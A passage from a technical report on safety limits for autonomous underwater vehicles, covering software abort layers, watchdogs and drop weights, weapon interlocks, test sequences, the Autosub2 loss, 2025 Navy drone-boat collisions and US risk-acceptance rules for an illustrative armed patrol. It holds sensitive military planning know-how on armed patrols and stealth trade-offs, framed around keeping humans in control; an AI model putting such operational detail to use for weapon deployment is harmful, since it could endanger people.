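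In this design, the software also keeps the abort in force until someone collects the vehicle. A leak may stop as the vehicle rises, because the water pressure falls. Without a stored abort, the software would find no leak on the next tick and send the vehicle back down with water in its hull.

Operator clearance ranks just below safety. The vehicle dives near its ship, calibrates its compass and holds at depth until it receives an acoustic command to continue. In the worked example, the clearance does not expire. A patrol version should check on every tick that the clearance is still valid.

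The method's main attraction is that developers can add detail to the mission branch without touching the safety branch. Sprague and colleagues illustrate it with example missions, not sea trials. The ranking also works only while the ticks continue. If one action never returns control, or the program crashes, the safety check stops running, so something outside the program has to detect the failure.

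### Timers, drop weights, interlocks and logs

The Slocum, a widely used ocean glider, has a fallback for the loss of each layer of software. Its manual, Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider*, describes three kinds of abort:

| Abort | What the glider still trusts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | The software that moves the motors | It sets aside the mission and makes itself buoyant |
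| Out of band | Only the basic device drivers | It makes itself buoyant, and a human must end the abort |
| Hardware | No software | A circuit burns through a wire and drops a weight |

The hardware abort depends on a watchdog, a timer that the software must keep resetting. The watchdog drops the weight if the resets stop for 2 hours or 16 hours, depending on a connector on the circuit board. Teledyne Webb Research's sample mission aborts in software after 7,000 seconds without a reset. This gives the glider 200 seconds to start rising with its own pump before the two-hour timer drops the weight.

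Waiting 2 or 16 hours to respond to a software failure is too long for a propeller-driven patrol vehicle. If its software froze with the motor running at 1.5 m/s, it could travel 10.8 km in 2 hours or 86 km in 16. Its watchdog should cut the motor within minutes and drop the weight soon afterwards if the vehicle doesn't rise. The watchdog needs its own battery. Its reset should require a recent signal from every essential task, because otherwise one small routine could keep resetting it while the rest of the software is stuck.

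The sample mission also shows why copying settings is risky. It disables the limit on total mission time, although it does abort if the depth stays the same for two minutes, which can reveal a glider stuck on the bottom or a frozen sensor.

A drop weight can bring a vehicle up without pumps or propulsion, but only if the weight is heavier in water than whatever is holding the vehicle down. Dropping a 100 kg weight will not lift a hull that has taken on 200 kg of water beyond its reserve of buoyancy. Mud, corrosion or a net can also hold the weight in place, and some burn wires need salt water to dissolve quickly. After dropping the weight, the vehicle may be unable to dive again to avoid a ship.

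An abort command sent from a ship is a poor substitute for an onboard release. When the deep-diving research vehicle Nereus stopped responding in 2014, its team repeatedly sent abort codes without effect, according to a failure briefing published by UNOLS, an association of American research-ship operators. Almost 13 hours after the first attempt, the crew saw pieces of the vehicle floating.

On an armed vehicle, an interlock physically prevents a launch until several separate conditions are met. It should stay locked by default, with no power reaching the release mechanism. The mission computer can send a launch request, but the safety layer should control the power and independently check the permission, depth and launch count. Two locks give little extra protection if the same program opens both. An interlock can also fail because a contact sticks, water bridges two wires, or a technician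 leaves a test bypass in place. A sensor should therefore report the actual position of each lock, and an inspector should look for bypasses before every patrol.

Logs help engineers find out whether these protections worked. In December 2024, a vehicle log from MBARI (2024) recorded that an AUV had gone about 10 m too deep. Within a second, the software paused four scheduled commands and started a default mission. That mission did not quite fit the situation, because it began with a 68-second routine for leaving a docking station when the vehicle was apparently already swimming free.

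A log can also omit important events if the program that writes it fails, and it can be lost if the vehicle sinks. The safety layer should therefore keep its own record of each limit, measurement and response. An armed vehicle should carry a copy of this record in a recoverable, crash-resistant recorder.

### A test sequence

Tests should begin where a failure costs nothing, and each stage should add something that the previous one could not represent.

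The Slocum glider's software can run simulations on the computer alone, on the computer with its control electronics, or on a complete glider on a bench. On the bench, the real fins and pumps move while the software supplies an artificial depth and position. Teledyne Webb Research describes the simulated physics as far from perfect but generally adequate for checking software and missions. The company also warns operators never to launch a glider with the simulation file still on board.

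Engineers can test the safety layer especially harshly at this stage by replacing the mission software with a program that sends dangerous commands. The program should command impossible depths, steer the vehicle toward every boundary at full speed, reverse its commands every second and stop responding. If the layer keeps the vehicle within its limits throughout, staying within them depends much less on how well a learned planner behaves.

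The Slocum simulator can simulate a wrong altimeter height, a jammed buoyancy pump, a shifted GPS position, a drifting pressure sensor, a leak signal, exhausted memory or a lost satellite connection. The tester sets when each fault starts and stops and how likely it is at each reading. Intermittent faults are worth the extra time to test, because a sensor that fails for two seconds in every minute may never trigger a rule that waits for five seconds of bad readings.

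**A supervised range.** The vehicle then runs in closed, fairly shallow water with a support boat, an independent tracking system and a way to recover it from the bottom. Here the team deliberately breaks every limit. It can usually move the limit instead of taking the vehicle somewhere dangerous:

| Limit or protection | Deliberate breach | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | Set the limit at 5 m and order a dive to 10 m | The vehicle climbs, and the support boat sees it surface |
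| Height above the seabed | Set a high minimum over a flat bottom | The vehicle climbs before crossing it |
| Zone boundary | Draw a small zone and order a route out of it | The independently tracked position stays inside the outer line |
| Mission time | Lend control for 10 minutes to a 30-minute mission | The mission ends at 10 minutes |
| Battery and motor current | Set thresholds that normal running will cross | The correct safe mode starts for each |
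| Hull pressure | Let air into the hull on the bench | The vehicle reports a leak and refuses to start |
| Navigation error | Feed in a false GPS position | The vehicle reports the mismatch and keeps its weapons locked |
| Check-in | Switch off the shore station | The loss-of-contact plan runs in order |
| Watchdog and drop weight | Freeze the main computer | The motor stops, the weight falls and the vehicle rises |
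| Permission to use force | Send expired, repeated and wrongly addressed orders to a vehicle with an inert load | The lock stays closed, and its sensor confirms this |

Moving the depth limit to 5 m tests the vehicle's response to the limit, but not the sensor or the hull at 300 m. Those also need a test in a pressure chamber or a deep test on a line. The ten tests can be combined into 45 pairs. A team may not have time to run every pair at sea, but it can run them in simulation and repeat the worst ones on the range, such as a lost link with a low battery.

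Tests should lengthen the time without contact in stages. The first submerged run might last 20 minutes, followed by runs of one, three and twelve hours. The operators should receive only what they would receive on patrol, while a separate safety team tracks the vehicle and can stop the test. Afterwards, the team can compare the vehicle's estimate of its track with the true one. The team should explain every fault at one duration before trying a longer one.

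The team should restart the test sequence after a change to the safety layer. If only the mission software has changed, and its connection to the safety layer has not, the team can repeat a smaller set of breaches.

### Was RU30's over-depth abort a planned test?

Rutgers University runs a small version of this sequence each time it launches a glider. On 9 April 2026 at 14:30:43, its glider RU30 aborted a mission because it had gone too deep (Rutgers University, 2026). The log entry looks like an emergency when read by itself.

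It was almost certainly a planned test. The mission file was named OD.MI, presumably for "over-depth". In the launch checklist in Rutgers University's *Slocum Deployment* (2021), staff run a similarly named file, odctd.mi, and confirm that the glider aborts for over-depth. A boat crew watches it submerge and resurface, and staff record the time of the abort as the start of the deployment. They then run a test mission of less than 20 minutes before the main one.

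RU30's April log fits this order. The mission after the abort ended normally, and the operators started the main mission at 15:33, about an hour after the abort. RU30 also had an over-depth abort during OD.MI in November 2025 (Rutgers University, 2025), and another glider, RU37, had one during a mission named od5.mi in June 2026 (Rutgers University, 2026). The April log contains no statement that the abort was deliberate, but three matching events and a written procedure make another explanation very unlikely.

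The test takes little effort and checks the depth sensor, abort software and buoyancy pump together in the water where the glider will work. It does not test the burn wire, the watchdog or the hull at full depth. Following the checklist, staff then compare two pressure sensors, check that the altimeter has found the real bottom, and see whether the glider holds its heading. They begin the main mission with hourly contacts. If the final interval between contacts will be three hours, they set the backup timer to four.

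A patrol log should label planned breaches so that readers can tell tests from emergencies. It should also keep the details of every abort. RU30's November summary counted three aborts since the last reset but gave details of only the latest.

A reviewer should ask about another item in the April log. As the main mission started, the software warned twice that the maximum burn time was set to 43,200 seconds, above a threshold of 18,000. The operators may have had a good reason for that setting, but for an armed patrol, somebody should write the reason down before the vehicle dives.

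### Autosub2 and the risk of losing a vehicle

An abort can cause a loss if it was designed for a different environment. The British research vehicle Autosub2 was lost on 16 February 2005 under 250 m of ice, about 15 km from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*). It had already completed one mission under the shelf. A beacon gave the team its exact location, but they could not reach it (National Oceanography Centre, *The Story of Autosub*).

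Nobody could examine Autosub2 after it was lost under an ice shelf, so the inquiry had to judge which failures were most likely. It concluded that a loss of power and an abort command were equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). An abort that sends a vehicle upwards usually saves it in open water, but under an ice shelf it can pin the vehicle against the ice. Surfacing is also risky, though less so, for a vehicle patrolling under a shipping lane or near a hostile coast.

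The inquiry estimated a 52% chance that the underlying fault arose during manufacture or assembly and a 25% chance that it arose during maintenance. Design accounted for 14%, operations for 7% and outside factors for 1%. If these estimates are right, testing a design or one prototype misses most of the risk. Each vehicle needs to be tested individually, and tested again after anyone opens it. The inquiry drew particular attention to electrical connectors and wiring, and called the lack of formal risk procedures a major management weakness.

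The National Oceanography Centre then developed such a procedure for the next vehicle, Autosub3. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, explain how it works:

1. The owner decides what probability of losing the vehicle is acceptable for the campaign.
2. Engineers list the faults from earlier missions, 67 in this case.
3. Experts estimate the probability that each fault would cause a loss in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.
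4. Analysts combine these estimates, separately for optimistic and pessimistic experts, with the distances at which faults occurred. This gives the chance of survival over a given distance.
5. If the risk is too high, the team fixes faults, changes the missions or drops them.

Eight outside experts judged most of the faults, and the centre's own staff judged those from the last trials. The outside experts disagreed widely, and the table shows the lowest and highest average among them. The last column applies those averages to a 100 km run at Autosub3's recorded rate of 67 faults in 2,184 km, or about 3.07 per 100 km. If $p$ is the chance that a fault causes a loss, the risk of loss over that distance is about $1-e^{-3.07p}$.

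| Environment | Average chance that a fault causes a loss | Rough risk over 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2–7.2% | 0.6–20% |
| Coastal water | 0.3–9.8% | 1–26% |
| Under sea ice | 1.7–28% | 5–58% |
| Under an ice shelf | 7–39% | 19–70% |

This rough calculation probably overstates the risk, because it ignores repairs and because many of the faults came from trials designed to find them. But it shows that the result depends heavily on which expert's estimate is used. In open water, the highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest. The risk also depends heavily on the environment, so a good record in open water does not establish that a vehicle will do as well on a patrol where it cannot safely surface.

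Even the optimistic experts put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 98% for a line that jammed the propulsion motor and 89% for a flooded fin actuator. They put it at 73% for an unnecessary abort, which occurred when the release system could not communicate with the depth controller for 403 seconds. A safety layer that aborts too readily can therefore be as dangerous as one that aborts too late.

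The analysis also helped the team choose a monitoring distance, which is how far the vehicle travels under observation before it goes under the ice. Early faults then occur where the team can still recover the vehicle. A patrol planner can likewise keep the vehicle close to its recovery team for the first few hours.

In January 2009, Autosub3 covered 510 km under the Pine Island Glacier ice shelf. It had a serious incident 55 km into the fifth of its eight missions. The team recalculated the risk, the owner accepted it, and the vehicle survived the remaining missions. At the rate used in the table, even the lowest expert average implies a two-in-three chance of loss over 510 km. One campaign is too little evidence to tell whether repairs and monitoring reduced the risk, the experts were too pessimistic, or the team was lucky.

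In other records, loss rates also vary with the vehicle's design and where it operates. Griffiths and Trembanis report that eight of the first ten Seagliders were lost, but only two of the next twelve by September 2005. They believed that none of about 150 vehicles made by Hydroid had been lost. The Swedish vehicle Ran operated under Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier in 2019 and disappeared on a return expedition, according to The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf*.

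### The 2025 drone-boat collisions

Two accidents in US Navy tests show that the connection between a vehicle and its autonomy software can fail, even at the surface with people nearby. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another uncrewed boat hit its side, rode up over the deck and fell back into the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies.

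A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The exact sequence of failures remains uncertain because this account did not come from a published investigation.

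Both accidents suggest additions to the test sequence. A vehicle under tow should have a physical lock on its propulsion that no software command can open. Testers should also cut, delay and garble the messages between the main and mission computers at full speed, with a second vehicle nearby in simulation. The moving vehicle must avoid a stopped one without relying on a message from it. These tests matter even more for UUVs, because nobody on a support boat would see the same failure at 100 m.

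### What testing cannot prove

A long run of clean missions gives less assurance than it seems to. If each mission has the same independent probability $p$ of a failure, the chance of $n$ missions without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well for about 30 missions or more.

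| Clean missions | Upper bound on failures per mission | Chance of at least one failure in 50 patrols at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost certain |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A record of 100 missions without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, though the true rate may be far lower. One failure in those 100 missions would raise the upper bound from 3% to about 4.7%. Autosub2's single success under the ice shelf could rule out only very high failure rates.

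The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent and resemble the patrol. A hundred runs in the same calm bay, with the same crew and vehicle, may only repeat one easy test. Testers can simulate thousands of missions, but these reveal only the failures someone has built into the simulator. An opponent who studies the vehicle will look for conditions the testers missed.

Deliberate breaches make better use of limited test time than ordinary missions, because a mission in which the vehicle never approaches its depth limit does not test that limit. Suppose the mission software has gone 100 missions without exceeding the depth limit, and the safety layer has stopped all 30 deliberate breaches. The upper bounds on their failure rates are about 3% and 10%. If the two fail independently, the chance that a mission exceeds the limit and the layer does not stop it is roughly 0.3%. Supporting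 the same figure without testing the layer separately would take about 1,000 clean missions. But if both rely on the same faulty pressure sensor, the true figure could be close to 3%.

For an armed vehicle, even a 0.3% failure rate may be far too high. A navy would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show by testing alone that a weapon lock fails less than once in 10,000 demands. It can automate many of these trials on a bench, but it cannot reproduce every combination of corrosion, vibration, bad maintenance and hostile interference. The approving officer therefore also needs evidence that an inspector can check directly, for example that the release circuit has no power while the lock is closed.

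## Combining the limits for one patrol

A hypothetical patrol shows how the limits combine. A UUV spends ten days listening for vessels in a zone 20 km by 20 km. It makes this patrol twice, first unarmed in peacetime and then with one torpedo during a declared war. It travels at 1.5 m/s at a depth of 100 m, too far above the seabed for its Doppler log to work, so it cannot measure the current.

The planner assumes a current of at most 0.2 m/s, a navigation error of 0.5% of the distance travelled, and another 100 m to allow for error in the last position fix and room to turn. These are round numbers for illustration. A real plan needs measurements from the vehicle and the area.

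### The limits and the reasons for them

| Limit | Unarmed | Armed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | 20 km square, clear of shipping lanes and at least 20 km from any foreign territorial sea | Same, and closed to other traffic | A floating vehicle needs 28 hours to drift 20 km; closure removes vessels it could mistake for a target |
| Halt line | 2.5 km inside the edge | 1.1 km inside the edge | Covers the position error just before the next fix |
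| Depth | 70–130 m, with a forced climb at 120 m | Same | Stays below ships' hulls; a sinking vehicle may need 10 m to level out |
| Surfacing interval | 3 hours | 64 minutes, or sooner if it hears a possible target | Balances position error against collisions; the armed vehicle also needs recent orders |
| Check-in | A human decision at every surfacing | Same, by someone who can examine the sensor data and order an attack | A position signal alone does not update orders |
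| Permission to move and record | 7 hours | 3 hours | Allows for one failed contact |
| Permission to use force | None | 30 minutes from the human's decision, or one launch | Another ship could arrive, or the first launch could be a mistake |
| Target rule | Report only | One submerged contact that a human has examined and named | Sound alone cannot settle nationality or exclude a nuclear-armed submarine |
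| Launch area | None | A 7.8 km square in the middle | Keeps a torpedo with a 5 km maximum run inside the zone |
| Safe state | Afloat near the centre, lights and beacon on, recovery ship within 8 hours | Weapons locked first, then the same, recovery ship within 2 hours | Others have more reason to seize a vehicle with a torpedo |

The unarmed vehicle's halt line has to allow for 3 hours 13 minutes, because after the nominal three-hour interval the vehicle may need another 10 minutes to climb and 3 to get a fix. This margin leaves it a 15 km square to patrol, or 56% of the zone. The armed vehicle surfaces more often and can patrol 79% of the zone, but it is allowed to launch in only 15%.

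Under the target rule, many submarines will escape while the vehicle surfaces and waits for a decision. A commander who wants fewer to escape should first add a relay or a towed buoy, which shortens the delay without letting software choose the target.

The recovery point is in the middle because the vehicle may have to find it without GPS. Suppose the unarmed vehicle surfaces in a corner of its patrol area, gets neither a fix nor a contact, and sets off for the centre by dead reckoning. It could end up about 4 km from the centre, still nearly 6 km inside the zone. The same current would take about eight hours to carry it out. Wind could shorten that, so the planner should check the forecast as well as the ship's distance.

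### How the interval changes the usable area

In a square zone with sides of length $L$, a margin $M$ on every side leaves a usable share of

$$\left(1-\frac{2M}{L}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to the 20 km zone, leaving out the fixed 100 m and the delays at each surfacing.

| Time between position fixes | Margin for current alone | Usable, current alone | Usable, current and 0.5% error | Usable with seabed-referenced speed and 0.5% error |
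|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.72 km | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| 3 hours | 2.16 km | 61% | 60% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 4.32 km | 32% | 30% | 97% |
| 12 hours | 8.64 km | 2% | 1% | 94% |

A patrol with position fixes every 12 hours breaks no limit, but it is pointless because the usable area is a square 2.7 km across, which the vehicle crosses in half an hour.

A vehicle that cannot measure its speed over the seabed therefore needs a fix at least about every three hours in a zone this size. If it has to stay down longer, the planner can move the patrol closer to the seabed, where the Doppler log works, or ask for a bigger zone. Doubling the sides of the zone allows twice the time between fixes while keeping the same share of the zone usable. The margin depends as much on the assumed current as on the interval, so if the real current is 0.4 m/s, a three-hour interval needs the margin that the table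 gives for six hours.

A working Doppler log keeps navigation accurate enough for a 12-hour interval between surfacings, but it doesn't keep the vehicle's orders up to date. With the same delays at the surface, one failed contact would leave the vehicle without a human decision for almost 25 hours. If the log loses its echo from the seabed, a current of 0.2 m/s uses up the whole 324 m allowance in 27 minutes, so the vehicle should surface for a fix soon afterward and not wait for the scheduled time.

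Changing the contact interval also changes other limits, so a planner who changes one number has to recalculate the whole table. If the commander of the armed patrol lengthened the interval from 64 minutes to three hours, the vehicle would surface about 70 times in ten days instead of 160. But the longest silence after one failed contact would rise from 3 hours to 6 hours 52 minutes, and the launch area would shrink from 15% of the zone to 6%. The three-hour permission to move would also expire before the vehicle finished its first scheduled contact, so every patrol leg would end in an abort.

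### Which hazards each limit reduces

"Both" in this table means that the limit helps in one way and hurts in another.

| Limit | Collision | Loss or capture | Straying into foreign waters | Outdated orders | Attack on the wrong vessel | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone and exclusion areas | Helps | Helps | Helps | No effect | Helps | Helps |
| More frequent surfacing | Worse | Both | Helps | Helps | No effect | Both |
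| Human check-in | Worse | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Expiring permissions | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Strict target rule | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps | Helps |
| Floating safe state | Worse | Both | Worse | Helps | Helps | Both |
| Safety layer | Both | Both | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Collision is the risk that these limits control least well. Surfacing more often brings the vehicle into traffic more often, a check-in keeps it at the surface while it waits for a person's decision, and a safe state that makes it float leaves it there. A safety layer can stop a dangerous ascent, but it can also cause one if it raises a false alarm. The planner should therefore choose surfacing points with little traffic before setting the time between surfacings.

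Frequent surfacing can also both reduce and increase the risk of loss, because operators learn of faults sooner but others are more likely to detect the vehicle. At the illustrative 2% chance of detection per surfacing used earlier, the unarmed vehicle would have a 76% chance of being detected at least once in ten days, and the armed one 96%. Surfacing every 12 hours would still leave about a one-in-three chance. A patrol this long should have a plan for being discovered, including what its government will say.

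More frequent surfacing is rated "no effect" for attacks on the wrong vessel because a position fix and new orders do not improve the classifier.

### What to do when limits conflict

Two limits can conflict, so the vehicle needs a fixed order of priority. The Department of Defense advises putting people's safety ahead of saving an uncrewed vehicle. An armed vehicle should lock its weapons first. Any vehicle should then avoid endangering people, stay out of foreign waters, and preserve itself, in that order, with secrecy and the mission last.

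If the three-hour timer runs out while a ship is overhead, for example, the vehicle should stay down and head for the centre of the zone. In 30 minutes it moves up to 2.7 km inwards, while its position error grows by less than 400 m, so the delay does not bring it closer to the boundary. If the traffic still hasn't cleared by then, the vehicle should go to a surfacing point the planner has already chosen. A vehicle that kept circling near the halt line would need a wider margin.

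Commanders will mostly want to relax limits for stealth, and they can do some of this freely. The vehicle can vary when and where it surfaces, as long as it stays within the maximum interval. It can also send only the short report, keep bulky recordings on board until it is recovered, and skip position signals between check-ins.

Other changes need something in return:

| Change for stealth | What has to compensate |
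|---|---|
| Longer surfacing interval | A smaller patrol area or a working Doppler log, and weapons locked for the added time |
| No public notice to shipping (unarmed patrol) | More distance from traffic and a reliable way to detect hulls overhead |
| Shorter wait at the surface | The vehicle holds nearby at depth with weapons locked and returns for the decision |
| No lights after a failure | A recovery ship close enough to warn others away |

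The armed patrol depends on a closed zone, so its commander cannot drop the notice to shipping. The notice reveals that something is happening, but it need not give the reason and can cover a much larger area than the patrol, which protects the vehicle's position.

Some events should end the mission however important secrecy is:

- the vehicle cannot get a fix before its position error reaches the margin;
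- two check-ins in a row fail;
- the weapon lock's sensor disagrees with its command;
- the safety layer is off, or has restarted without explanation;
- the battery reaches the reserve for the trip to the recovery point and the wait there.

The vehicle then goes to its recovery point and stays in its safe state until a human releases it.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk remains after all this, and a named person has to accept it before the vehicle dives. American military programmes use the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), a standard that rates each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and its probability. Any accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity levels. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88 Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) sets out who may accept each level of risk. For a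 hazard that could kill, the two documents combine as follows:

| Probability over the vehicle's life | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen at some point, or more often | High | The acquisition executive of the service, its top buying official |
| Unlikely but possible | Serious | An official at program executive officer level, who oversees a group of programmes |
| So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen, generally below one in a million | Medium | The program manager |

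A program manager can therefore accept a potentially fatal hazard without higher approval only if its probability is extremely low. Missions without failures are not enough to show this, since even 3,000 of them rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%. Unless the program has much stronger evidence from the vehicle's design, a more senior official should decide whether to accept the risk of a fatal collision or a wrong launch. For serious and high risks, a representative of the forces that will use the vehicle must also formally agree.

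The standard treats software differently, because past failures are a poor guide to how often a particular program will fail. The amount of analysis and testing required depends on how much control the software has and how bad the result could be. Software that could cause a fatal accident with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene needs the most, including a code review. Adding an independent safety layer does not lower the requirement for a fatal hazard. Requiring a human or another authorised controller to complete the command can lower it by one level, but only with several independent protections against each dangerous condition. The programme manager must either fund any required work that was skipped or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

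MIL-STD-882E also ranks the ways to reduce a hazard, from most to least preferred: removing it by design, changing the design to reduce it, building in protective features, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. For the invented patrol, leaving the torpedo ashore removes the launch hazard, while a lock only reduces it. An instruction telling operators not to attack near civilian ships is a procedure, so it ranks lowest, and the standard advises against relying on procedures alone for hazards this severe.

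An official's acceptance of risk applies only to a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment, as Gill (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E*, a consultant's briefing on the standard. An official who accepted the risk of a three-hour interval has not accepted that of a 12-hour one. If a fault turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the fleet must stay in port until someone accepts the higher risk. Gill recommends that a temporary acceptance come with a deadline for funding and making the repair. For skipping any of its safety precepts, the Department of Defense's 2021 guide for uncrewed systems also calls for a written engineering reason and the approval of the official who accepts the risk.

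An approver should use the current edition of the standard and check the 2012 definitions against it. A catalogue lists the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) as active.

This process covers accidents. It isn't used to decide whether an attack would be lawful, whether a target is worth the risk of nuclear escalation, or whether a weapon passes the Pentagon's separate review of autonomous weapons. Gill notes that for a vehicle already in service, the operational commander's risk decision in effect becomes the user's agreement or refusal, while acquisition officials still decide whether to formally accept the risk. An armed patrol needs both the commander's agreement and the officials' formal acceptance.

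### The new American organisations

The United States reorganised its work on uncrewed systems several times in 2026, which makes it harder to tell who should sign. On 29 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a Pentagon portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (DRPM-UxS). MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* reports that the manager sets joint technical standards and has authority over UUVs, in coordination with the manager for submarines.

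The Navy then set up two bodies of its own, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*. A portfolio manager, DRPM RAS, handles buying, budgets and technical standards. The new development centre, RASWDC, tests equipment and works out how the fleet should use it, but does not take command of existing units.

A larger change may come from Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability and a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a choice of commander. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports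 doubts about support for the command in Congress.

None of these accounts names a new authority for accepting safety risks. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects most acquisition funding and execution to stay with the military departments, so risk acceptance for a Navy UUV probably stays in the Navy's acquisition chain. But two portfolio managers now set technical standards, and a third organisation writes the tactics. For example, RASWDC might recommend a longer surfacing interval, which would require a new risk acceptance even if no equipment changed. The patrol's approver should get the accepting official's name in writing, not just the office.

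### Questions to ask before approving the patrol

If the answer to a question is "we don't know," the approver should refuse until someone finds out. The questions about attacks and weapon locks apply only to the armed patrol.

| Question | Refuse if |
|---|---|
| How wrong could the vehicle's position be just before its next fix? | The planner used an average test run or guessed the current |
| How long could the vehicle go without a human decision if one contact fails? | The answer is just the planned surfacing interval |
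| What happens if nobody answers a check-in? | The vehicle carries on indefinitely, or keeps its permission to attack for longer |
| Where will it float if it fails, and who can reach it first? | It could drift into a shipping lane or foreign waters before recovery, or a rival is closer |
| What will the person ordering an attack be able to examine? | Only the software's label and confidence score |
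| Which other vessels could enter the launch area before the permission expires? | Nobody has studied the traffic, or a nuclear-armed submarine could be there and political leaders have not accepted that risk |
| Could one fault open every weapon lock? | The locks share a program, sensor or power supply that could do so |
| Has a team deliberately breached every limit on this vehicle with its current safety layer? | The evidence comes only from uneventful missions, a different vehicle or an older safety layer |
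| What has changed since officials accepted the risk? | The interval, area, software or weapon has changed without a new assessment |
| Who accepted each serious or high risk, and did the user's representative agree? | Nobody can produce the names and signatures |
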